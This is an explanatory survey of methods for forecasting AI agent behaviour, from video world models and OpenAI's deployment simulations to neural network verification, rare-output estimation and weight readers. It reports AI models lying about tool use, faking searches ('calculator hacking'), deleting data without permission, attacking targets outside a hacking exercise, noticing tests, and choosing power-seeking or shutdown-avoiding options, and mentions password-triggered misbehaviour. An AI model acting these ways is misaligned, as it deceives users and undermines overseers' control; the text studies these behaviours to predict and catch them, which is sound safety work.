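Since 2025, several groups have tested simulation on robots. Their world models are mostly video generators, which take a camera image and a movement command and predict the images that follow. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran robot policies in such a generator and used a vision-language model to judge from the video whether the robot had completed its task. The simulation ranked the policies correctly. It reproduced the robot arm's movements accurately, but it reproduced the objects the arm touched less accurately.

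*RoboWorld* (2026) used the same approach for eight policies that already had scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.989, and the evaluation took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end processor. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 50 simulated trials of each policy with 20 real ones, and the correlation was 0.88.

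These figures don't measure how accurate the forecast for any one policy is. If the simulated success rates of three robots are 30%, 60% and 90%, and the real ones are 10%, 40% and 70%, the correlation is perfect but each forecast is 20 percentage points too high. Errors in that direction are common. In a small test with three policies and three tasks, *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that the robots did better in both of its world models than in reality. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause is that world models often show a robot completing a task when its grasp has failed. Further training on this problem reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, *DreamTrue* took its true outcomes from a conventional simulator. It also supplied the action sequences in advance, so it didn't test how an agent would react to the generated images.

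Whether the method works can depend on the choice of world model. *RoboScape* (2025) saved one robot policy at many stages of its training and ran the same saved versions in three world models. Success rates in one world model had a correlation of 0.95 with those in a conventional simulator, but the correlations for the other two were low.

A world model that has predicted earlier agents well may also fail on a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A policy can exploit such a flaw without anything like an intent to deceive, if it happens to make a movement that the video generator wrongly shows succeeding.

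### Simulating language agents

The state of an agent built on a language model includes all the text it has received and everything its tools can reach. Copying the agent means copying its harness and saved memory as well as its weights. The world model has to supply whatever would come from outside, including the user's next message, the output of each command, the contents of web pages and messages from other agents. A simulation of one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have missed the agent's new goal unless the simulation included the message that supplied it.

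Random token sampling also makes prediction harder. Two copies of an agent that receive the same request may reason differently, call different tools and so receive different inputs from then on. Over a long task, the predictor can realistically hope to forecast only how often an agent will do something, rather than its exact actions.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by simulating only one turn. They take real conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have a new model write the next reply. Another language model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind in these replies is the forecast of its rate after release. Simulating one turn keeps errors from building up across turns, but it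 doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 used a procedure they had updated after the model's release, but they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They later corrected some errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with. The table shows some of the best and worst results, per 100,000 replies.

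| Misbehaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that simulation would have revealed it before release. But their forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

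Across three releases, two of them analysed in retrospect, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor would have been about as accurate overall. Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8.

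To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own deployment. This ruled out changes in what users were asking, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, so, as in Sokoban, the agent's surroundings were harder to reproduce than the agent. Without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

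Counting some kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, required attributing goals or beliefs to the model, but generating the replies did not. For these kinds, the language model that checked the replies could also read the reasoning that came before them.

Outside researchers usually have no access to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so even a simulation that reproduced the model accurately would start from the wrong kind of situation.

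### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each call can change files or other systems. Running an untested agent on the real systems could cause the harm we are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

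To measure how realistic the simulation was, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. The test shows that the continuation looks plausible, but not that the agent would have taken the same actions with the real tools.

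Some evidence suggests that such simulations predict real behaviour. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI describes a simulation of its staff using the model as a coding agent. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would do seriously objectionable things, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it found increases of a similar size. However, some of the tasks continued in the simulation came from staff already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result wasn't purely a forecast.

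OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is uncertain with so few cases. Estimating the rate of much rarer behaviour would require other methods.

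Astra's written reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated continuations, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. An agent that recognises a test may act differently than in real use, because the fact that it is being tested is now part of its input. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning suggested it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

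The same system card describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that shows how much a forecast can depend on small details of the simulated world. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated all the tools, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. Anyone using these simulations to predict Astra's behaviour in a real exercise would need to know which instructions it will receive.

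## Calculating behaviour without running every case

A simulation covers only the situations someone thinks to simulate. But because the weights determine the agent's response to every input, one calculation from them can sometimes cover a range of inputs, including many that nobody has tried.

### Bounds on a range of inputs

The simplest calculation of this kind replaces each input with an interval and works out an interval for every number the network computes. Suppose we know only that network A, which heads for the food in the corridor, is at a position a between 2 and 3, and that the food is at a position f between 5 and 8. The smallest possible value of f − a is 5 − 3 = 2, and the largest is 8 − 2 = 6. So h1 is between 2 and 6, while h2 is 0 because a − f is always negative. "Right" scores at least 2 and "left" scores 0, so A always goes right. This result covers eight situations if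 positions are whole numbers, and infinitely many if they can be fractions.

Interval bounds are never wrong, but they can be too wide to prove anything. Suppose the agent's position a can be anywhere from 0 to 5 and the food is always one place to its right, so f = a + 1 and f is between 1 and 6. The true value of f − a is always 1. But if we treat the two ranges separately, f − a could be anything from 1 − 5 = −4 to 6 − 0 = 6, so we can't tell which way A will move. The range is too wide because it includes impossible situations, such as an agent at 5 with food at 1.

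We can fix this by dividing the range of a into six equal pieces. Within each piece, f − a is between 1/6 and 11/6, so six calculations prove that A always goes right. The number of calculations rises steeply with the number of inputs. Dividing each of ten inputs into six pieces gives about 60 million combinations, and an agent that plays from the screen has thousands of inputs. We could also substitute a + 1 for f, which gives f − a = 1, but such substitutions stop being simple after the first layer of ReLUs.

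An exact method has to account for whether each ReLU is on, so that its output equals its input, or off, so that its output is 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and a standard algorithm can check whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. With its two ReLUs, A has at most four cases to check, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, which is also the number of conversations on Block's list.

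The solver Reluplex tries to delay this splitting into cases (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). It keeps a provisional value for every unit, even where the values contradict each other, and repairs the contradictions one ReLU at a time (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2019). When it does split, it creates one problem with the ReLU on and another with it off. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and report that the solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods (*Reluplex*, 2017).

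### Hard questions and unanswerable ones

Reluplex can still face exponentially many cases. Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. We can quickly check a proposed input, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input, or rules it out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

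The proof concerns the worst case, and many networks, including A, are easy to verify. Interval bounds are quick to compute for any network because the method sometimes gives no answer.

Some questions about a network's long-run behaviour have no general method of solution. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into its next step, which gives it a memory. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network can run any computer program if its activations have unlimited precision, because it can then store an unlimited memory in the digits of a single number. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no procedure can determine, for every such idealised network, whether it will ever take a certain action.

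Real agents have finite precision. If an agent stores 1,000 activations of 16 bits each, its memory has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If its surroundings are deterministic and also have finitely many states, the whole system must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Questions about what the agent will ever do are therefore not undecidable in the strict sense. In principle, we can answer them by running the system until it repeats, though that may take far longer than the age of the universe. Neither undecidability nor this practical difficulty affects questions about a short period from a known starting point. To find out whether an agent will do something in its next 1,000 steps, we need to compute at most 1,000 steps, as long as we can also compute its surroundings.

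Rounding also weakens the proofs a little, because they usually assume exact arithmetic and the computer that runs the agent has finite precision. Rounding makes no difference when A's scores differ by at least 2, but a proof that one score beats another by a billionth might not hold on the real machine.

### Checking a policy together with its surroundings

The bounds so far concern a single response. To prove something about an event, we also have to include the agent's surroundings. *Model checking* does this when the surroundings are described completely, usually as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. Once we add a policy that picks one action in every state, only the transitions between states are left to chance, and we can calculate the probability of an event exactly.

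Suppose A stands at position 1 in a slippery corridor, with food at 3 and a pit at 0. Each step moves it one place in the direction it chose with probability 0.8, and one place the other way with probability 0.2. Write x₁ and x₂ for its chances of reaching the food without falling into the pit from positions 1 and 2. A always chooses "right" here, so

x₁ = 0.8 · x₂ and x₂ = 0.8 + 0.2 · x₁.

The solution is x₁ = 16/21, or about 76%. The two equations account for every possible rollout, including those in which the agent slips back and forth a hundred times.

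In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) does this for small networks whose weights a language model wrote. The software begins at the starting state, runs the network once in each state the policy can reach, and then solves equations like those above. The calculation uses the network's outputs rather than its weights, so reordering the hidden units can't change the result. In one task, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. The highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy is 0.822, and all six networks written for this task achieved it.

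The share of states in which a network chooses a best action can be a poor guide to how likely an event is. In one task, a taxi has to complete two jobs and refuel on the way. Two networks chose a best action in 39% of the states but completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. Gross also checked a safety rule that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose a best action in 98.4% of the states but had no chance of keeping the rule.

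All six networks written for the original two-job task completed it with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two failures came from states with two jobs already done, which the proof for the two-job task did not cover.

These networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, no memory and no randomness, and the largest task had 16,496 states. The result also depends on how the surroundings are described. If A slips with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, its chance of reaching the food is 62% rather than 76%. Someone can write down every transition for a taxi on a five-by-five grid, but not for a coding agent with internet access.

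### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In open-ended environments, we can usually only estimate how likely an agent is to do something. If we run the agent on n random inputs, an event with a probability far below 1/n will probably never occur, and we will estimate its probability as 0 whether it is one in a billion or a billion times smaller. The difference matters for a system that handles billions of requests, and a distribution shift can make a rare input common.

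Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to do better with the same amount of computation. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that tries to explain and predict what networks do from their internal workings. The quantity to estimate is

Pr( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D,

where D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 if the output has the property of interest.

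"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random text in eight styles, such as Spanish words or strings of hexadecimal digits. Running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, identified tokens whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with computation equivalent to 65,536 runs.

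One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) its new one, then

Pr( M(x) = t ) = average over q of [ p(x)/q(x) if M(x) = t, and 0 otherwise ].

Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and we find a distribution q that makes each input causing the event 10,000 times more likely. In 65,536 runs, we expect about 655 occurrences instead of 0.07. We weight each occurrence by 1/10,000, so the estimate is still about one in a million.

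The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each input token would affect the target token's score. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

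The other approach can estimate an event's probability without finding an input that causes it. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these in which the target token would have the highest score. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

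To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 on this scale, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Both versions of importance sampling did better than recombining activations, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on guessing the same figure for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones.

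Before scoring the methods, the researchers corrected each one's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone estimating an unknown risk might have no known probabilities to fit the formula to. The test also used independently drawn random tokens as inputs and single tokens as outputs, whereas a harmful action by an agent usually takes a long series of tokens.

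Importance sampling performed best here, but it fails if nobody can find the inputs that produce the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which one can't feasibly recover the input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that also operates on the final layer's activations instead of on text.

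### Extrapolating from the worst results so far

A request that a model refuses once might succeed on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no answer in a test is harmful, some requests have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest may show what a larger number of requests would produce.

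For each request they compute the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple rule. If Q(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln p by the same factor. The table gives an invented example in which that factor is 2.

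| Requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A harmful answer can become likely over many requests even when each request is very unlikely to produce one. If request i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 requests with a probability of one in 100,000 each, that chance is about 63%.

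In the main test, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they measured this as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be extremely small. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the misses must have been very large. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the other method.

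Forecasts of how *many* requests would pass a danger threshold were better. When they used 1,000 test requests and the probability of a telling keyword instead of the whole sentence, the average error was a factor of about 6, compared with about 11,000 for the alternative.

The same method worked for choices that suggest unwanted goals. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, keep it from being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues warn that a model may act differently when it isn't answering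 multiple-choice questions.

This method uses only the model's probabilities or repeated answers, and doesn't read the weights. Generating repeated answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes to reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and correcting the estimate for the steering.

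The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the line continues beyond the measured points. Jones and colleagues extended it by at most a factor of about a thousand. The forecasts would also miss misbehaviour that occurs only when the model receives a secret password, because ordinary requests might all have elicitation probabilities near zero, with no pattern that suggests what the password does.

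### Estimating outputs without running the network

ARC hopes to catch such cases by working from the weights. In May 2026 it published its most developed result so far. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. (This is Wilson Wu; the earlier paper is by Gabriel Wu.)

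Suppose that in the corridor network, a and f follow independent bell curves, a with mean 4 and standard deviation 3, and f with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. Then f − a also follows a bell curve, with mean 5 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The probability that f − a is above zero, and so that A goes right, is about 84%.

Deeper networks are harder because a ReLU changes the shape of the curve by setting all negative values to zero. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the new shape with numbers called cumulants, up to a chosen order K. The first are the means of the activations, and the next are their variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far the shape departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

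For networks of a fixed depth with n units in each layer, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes the required error is small enough and the network uses polynomials instead of ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling.

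The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. The typical error was under 30% for events with probabilities near two in a million, which would almost never occur in that many runs. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the running time in the current software.

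However, all these networks were untrained, with random weights. When the researchers used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random during training. They expect that a method for trained networks will have to separate the structure that training added from the remaining randomness, and will probably need a record of the training.

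ARC says in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". The challenge is a public contest, and it too uses random networks. According to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the current networks are 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026. The computing budget for each network is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs.

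In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure that rate. He thinks it very likely that an explanation of the rate exists, but more likely than not that finding such explanations is much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

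### Who specifies the event

None of these methods uses the agent's goals. The "goal" in Gross's ice grid is a square that a person labelled in the grid's description, and the calculation would be the same for an agent that wanted to avoid it. Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model will choose the power-seeking option without asking whether it wants power.

But a person always has to specify which event to look for. ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies the calculation to the network joined to a "catastrophe detector", which someone must supply. Wu and Hilton suggest that a language model could serve as the test. For example, to estimate how often a model writes faulty code, we could send its output to GPT-4 and define the event as GPT-4 reporting a bug. A test for lies would still have to attribute beliefs to the model.

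A person also has to choose the inputs, just as someone simulating the CoinRun agent has to think of moving the coin. For a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training, Wu and Hilton propose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet in use. The predictor then doesn't have to guess which inputs would make the model misbehave. However, the probability to be estimated may be tiny, and the test must be strict enough that the model could not trigger it by accident.

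If ARC succeeds with trained networks, its explanations might again refer to goals and beliefs. Wu and colleagues repeat ARC's conjecture that, given enough information about how training shaped a network, analysing its workings can match any estimate made by sampling. One could then estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing any games, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy. Christiano suggests that an explanation might reveal that a model "only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained", which would predict its behaviour from a belief. Random networks can't show whether explanations of trained ones will take this form, because they have not yet acquired any beliefs or goals through training.

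## Training a network to read another network's weights

ARC's calculations reason about one network at a time. Another approach is to learn from many. If we have thousands of trained networks and know some fact about each, we can train a further network to predict that fact from the weights. This further network is a weight reader, and researchers call the field weight-space learning. The usual recipe has four steps:

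1. Train or collect many networks, usually of the same design.
2. Label each one with a property, such as its accuracy, its training data or its response to a certain input.
3. Train the reader to predict the label from the weights.
4. Test the reader on networks that it did not see in training.

In the corridor, the label could be an agent's next step when it stands at 3 and the food is at 1. After training on enough networks like A and B, a reader network could predict that step for a new network without running it. But we would have to run every training network to get its label, and we could run the new one just as easily. The method is therefore useful only if it extends to cases where labels are hard to get. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) notes that if we already knew how to find the true label, we wouldn't need the reader network.

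Atkinson's main experiment used 60,000 image classifiers. Each began as a copy of SqueezeNet, a trained network with 1.2 million weights. Atkinson replaced about 400,000 of each copy's weights with random values and retrained the copy to recognise one class of object out of 1,000. The reader, a network with 400 million parameters, took the retrained weights as input and predicted the class. For new classifiers, the right class was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

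### Why the order of hidden units matters

A reader network that takes the weights as a plain list has to learn from examples that network A and its reordered version are the same agent. Larger networks have far too many orderings to include in the training set, and the reader tends to memorise the particular lists it was trained on.

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds copies of each training network with the hidden units in a different order and the label unchanged. Atkinson's results kept improving up to 400 copies per network. The right class was then the first guess 71.3% of the time and among the top ten guesses 86.2% of the time.

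We can also build the reader so that the order cannot affect its answer. For a network with one hidden layer, the reader can apply the same calculation to each hidden unit, keeping the unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, and add up the results. Suppose that for each unit it computes

(weight from f) × (weight to "right" − weight to "left").

For network A, the two units give 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and −1 × (0 − 1) = 1, so the sum is 2. Swapping the units changes only the order of addition. The altered version of A that walks away from the food gets −2, and B gets 0. This number distinguishes the three agents by how they respond to the food, and a network trained to read weights might learn to compute something like it.

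In deeper networks, a unit's outgoing weights are also incoming weights for the next layer, so we can't treat the units separately. A common solution is a graph neural network, which represents units as points and weights as the connections between them. Atkinson describes these networks as elegant but says they are slow and use a lot of memory. Other designs are more efficient because they reuse the same parameters for all interchangeable units, but they need careful work for each new type of network. Han and colleagues describe algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's, mainly to merge the two networks.

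Another remedy is to run the network on a few chosen inputs and give the reader only the outputs. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the outputs, so the problem disappears. Training can also adjust the inputs, along with the reader's parameters, to make the outputs as informative as possible. This method tests the network's behaviour more than it reads its weights, so it can miss differences that the chosen inputs don't reveal. For example, a reader given only the responses to food on the right could not tell A from B.

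Atkinson also tested whether the reader relied on what the classifiers do. He shuffled the units in a layer without making the matching change in the next one, which should scramble a network's behaviour but leave the general statistics of its weights much the same. If the reader had relied only on behaviour, its accuracy should have fallen to chance. Shuffling one layer lowered its accuracy but left it far better than chance, and shuffling more layers lowered it further. The reader was therefore relying partly on traces that training had left in the weights, whether or not they still affected the output.

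The reader also performed poorly when the task changed slightly. When Atkinson trained some classifiers to recognise two classes, the reader's top ten guesses included at least one of the two 56% of the time, but both only 8% of the time. In a separate test of how much data such readers need, Atkinson trained small recurrent networks with 5,000 weights each, some to accept any unbroken string of the letter "a" and others to accept only strings of even length. A reader needed more than 100,000 of these networks to tell the two kinds apart well.

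### Predicting an agent's score

For agents, the best-known weight readers predict return, the total reward an agent collects in a run. Two versions appeared in 2020. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) gives the policy a set of learned inputs, called probing states. The policy's responses form its *fingerprint*, which is the evaluator's only input. The evaluator divides the possible returns into equal ranges and outputs a probability for each. If it gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ranges centred on 5, 15 and 25, the predicted expected return is 16.

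To get the labels, the researchers ran each policy many times and counted how often its return fell in each range. Training then minimised

average over policies of KL( observed frequencies ‖ predicted probabilities ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the observation and is 0 when they match. The same training adjusted both the evaluator and the probing states.

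The researchers tested the method on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained the evaluator on randomly generated policies, excluding any with an average return above 30 out of a possible 100. They then used it to improve new policies without any further play, by changing each policy's weights in whatever direction raised the predicted return. For policies with no hidden layer, this reached a return of about 70 whether the evaluator received a fingerprint or the plain list of weights. For policies with a hidden layer of 30 units, the plain list didn't work, but a fingerprint from 20 probing states led to nearly perfect play. The evaluator had evidently learned which changes make a policy better, even for policies well beyond the range of its training examples.

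Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, gave the evaluator the policy's weights directly, as a flat list θ. They trained three kinds of function:

| Function | Input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| V(θ) | Weights | Average return from the start of a run |
| V(s, θ) | Weights and a state s | Average return from s onwards |
| Q(s, a, θ) | Weights, a state s and an action a | Average return after taking action a in s |

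Training V(θ) minimises the squared difference between the predicted and observed return of complete runs. The other two can learn from single steps by temporal-difference learning, which moves the prediction for the current state towards the reward just received plus the prediction for the next state.

In Swimmer, where a simulated worm has to move forward by bending its joints, new policies trained only to increase V(θ) had an average return of 297. The best policy the evaluator had learned from scored 225. These policies had no hidden layer. With deeper policies, Faccio and colleagues had similar success only in the simplest environments. They blame the number of weights. Hidden-unit permutations may also have contributed, since policies without a hidden layer have none.

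### Three states in Swimmer

*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same first author, combined the two approaches by adding fingerprints to V(θ). The policies had about 70,000 weights, and the evaluator normally used 200 probing states. The evaluator could assess a policy of a different design, because a fingerprint has the same format for any policy with the same inputs and actions. After training an evaluator on networks with two hidden layers, the researchers used it to train a policy with no hidden layers. That policy reached a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best network in the evaluator's training data.

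They then reduced the number of probing states to five. In Swimmer, they took three of the five learned states and recorded what an optimal policy did in them. They trained a randomly initialised policy to reproduce those three actions, with no other information about the task. It achieved a return of 355, against 364 for the policy it copied. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy trained on five state–action pairs achieved a return of 2,200. In Walker, a two-legged robot, the evaluator needed at least 50 probing states to train a policy with a return above 2,000.

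Very little information can specify a good policy, but only because the states are well chosen and the network smoothly fills in the actions for other states. The Swimmer agent never came close to one of its three states during a run, but that state was crucial because it made the agent's actions positive whenever the agent was far from the other two. The result doesn't mean that knowing the actions in three states is enough to predict every Swimmer agent. Faccio and colleagues note that different policies may need different probing states, and two policies with nearly the same return may act differently.

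### Return and the experimenter's goal

Return depends on a reward that the experimenter chose. In Swimmer, the reward is for moving forward, so the evaluator predicts how well a policy does that, whatever goal the policy itself may have. If the experimenter rewarded swimming backward instead, all the labels would change even though the agents stayed the same. An evaluator trained on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end would have given the same high score to an agent whose goal was the coin and one whose goal was to reach the wall.

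The same training could in principle teach the evaluator to predict an event. If the reward is 1 the first time the agent stands on a certain square and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability that it ever stands there. The evaluator would then need neither the agent's goal nor a separate world model, because the training labels would already reflect how the surroundings respond. For the same reason, its predictions could become wrong as soon as the surroundings changed.

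Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, removed the reward from training altogether. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The first network turns a policy's weights θ into between 1 and 16 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a new list of weights θ′. The new weights don't have to resemble the old ones. Training only minimises

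average over policies and sampled states s of ‖ π_θ(s) − π_θ′(s) ‖²,

where π_θ(s) is the action that the original policy takes in s and π_θ′(s) the action of the rebuilt one. This gives policies that act alike similar codes, even if their weights are very different.

To get varied examples, the researchers generated policies at random and kept those whose actions differed most from their neighbours'. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they compressed policies by a factor of up to 121,801. When they compressed policies of about 100,000 weights to a single number, the rebuilt policies did as well at the standard task as those in the dataset. The rebuilt policies recovered 68 to 79% of the performance at driving fast and 39 to 78% at staying high on the hills, depending on the size of the dataset. Few policies in the dataset stayed high, so the autoencoder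 had few examples of this to learn from.

Harder environments needed longer codes. Recovery for front flips by HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, rose from 54% with five numbers to 120% with sixteen, though with wide margins of error. Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that the number of dimensions needed depends on the environment's complexity, not the policy network's size. Their measure compares performance at a few tasks, so it doesn't show how closely each rebuilt policy follows its original step by step.

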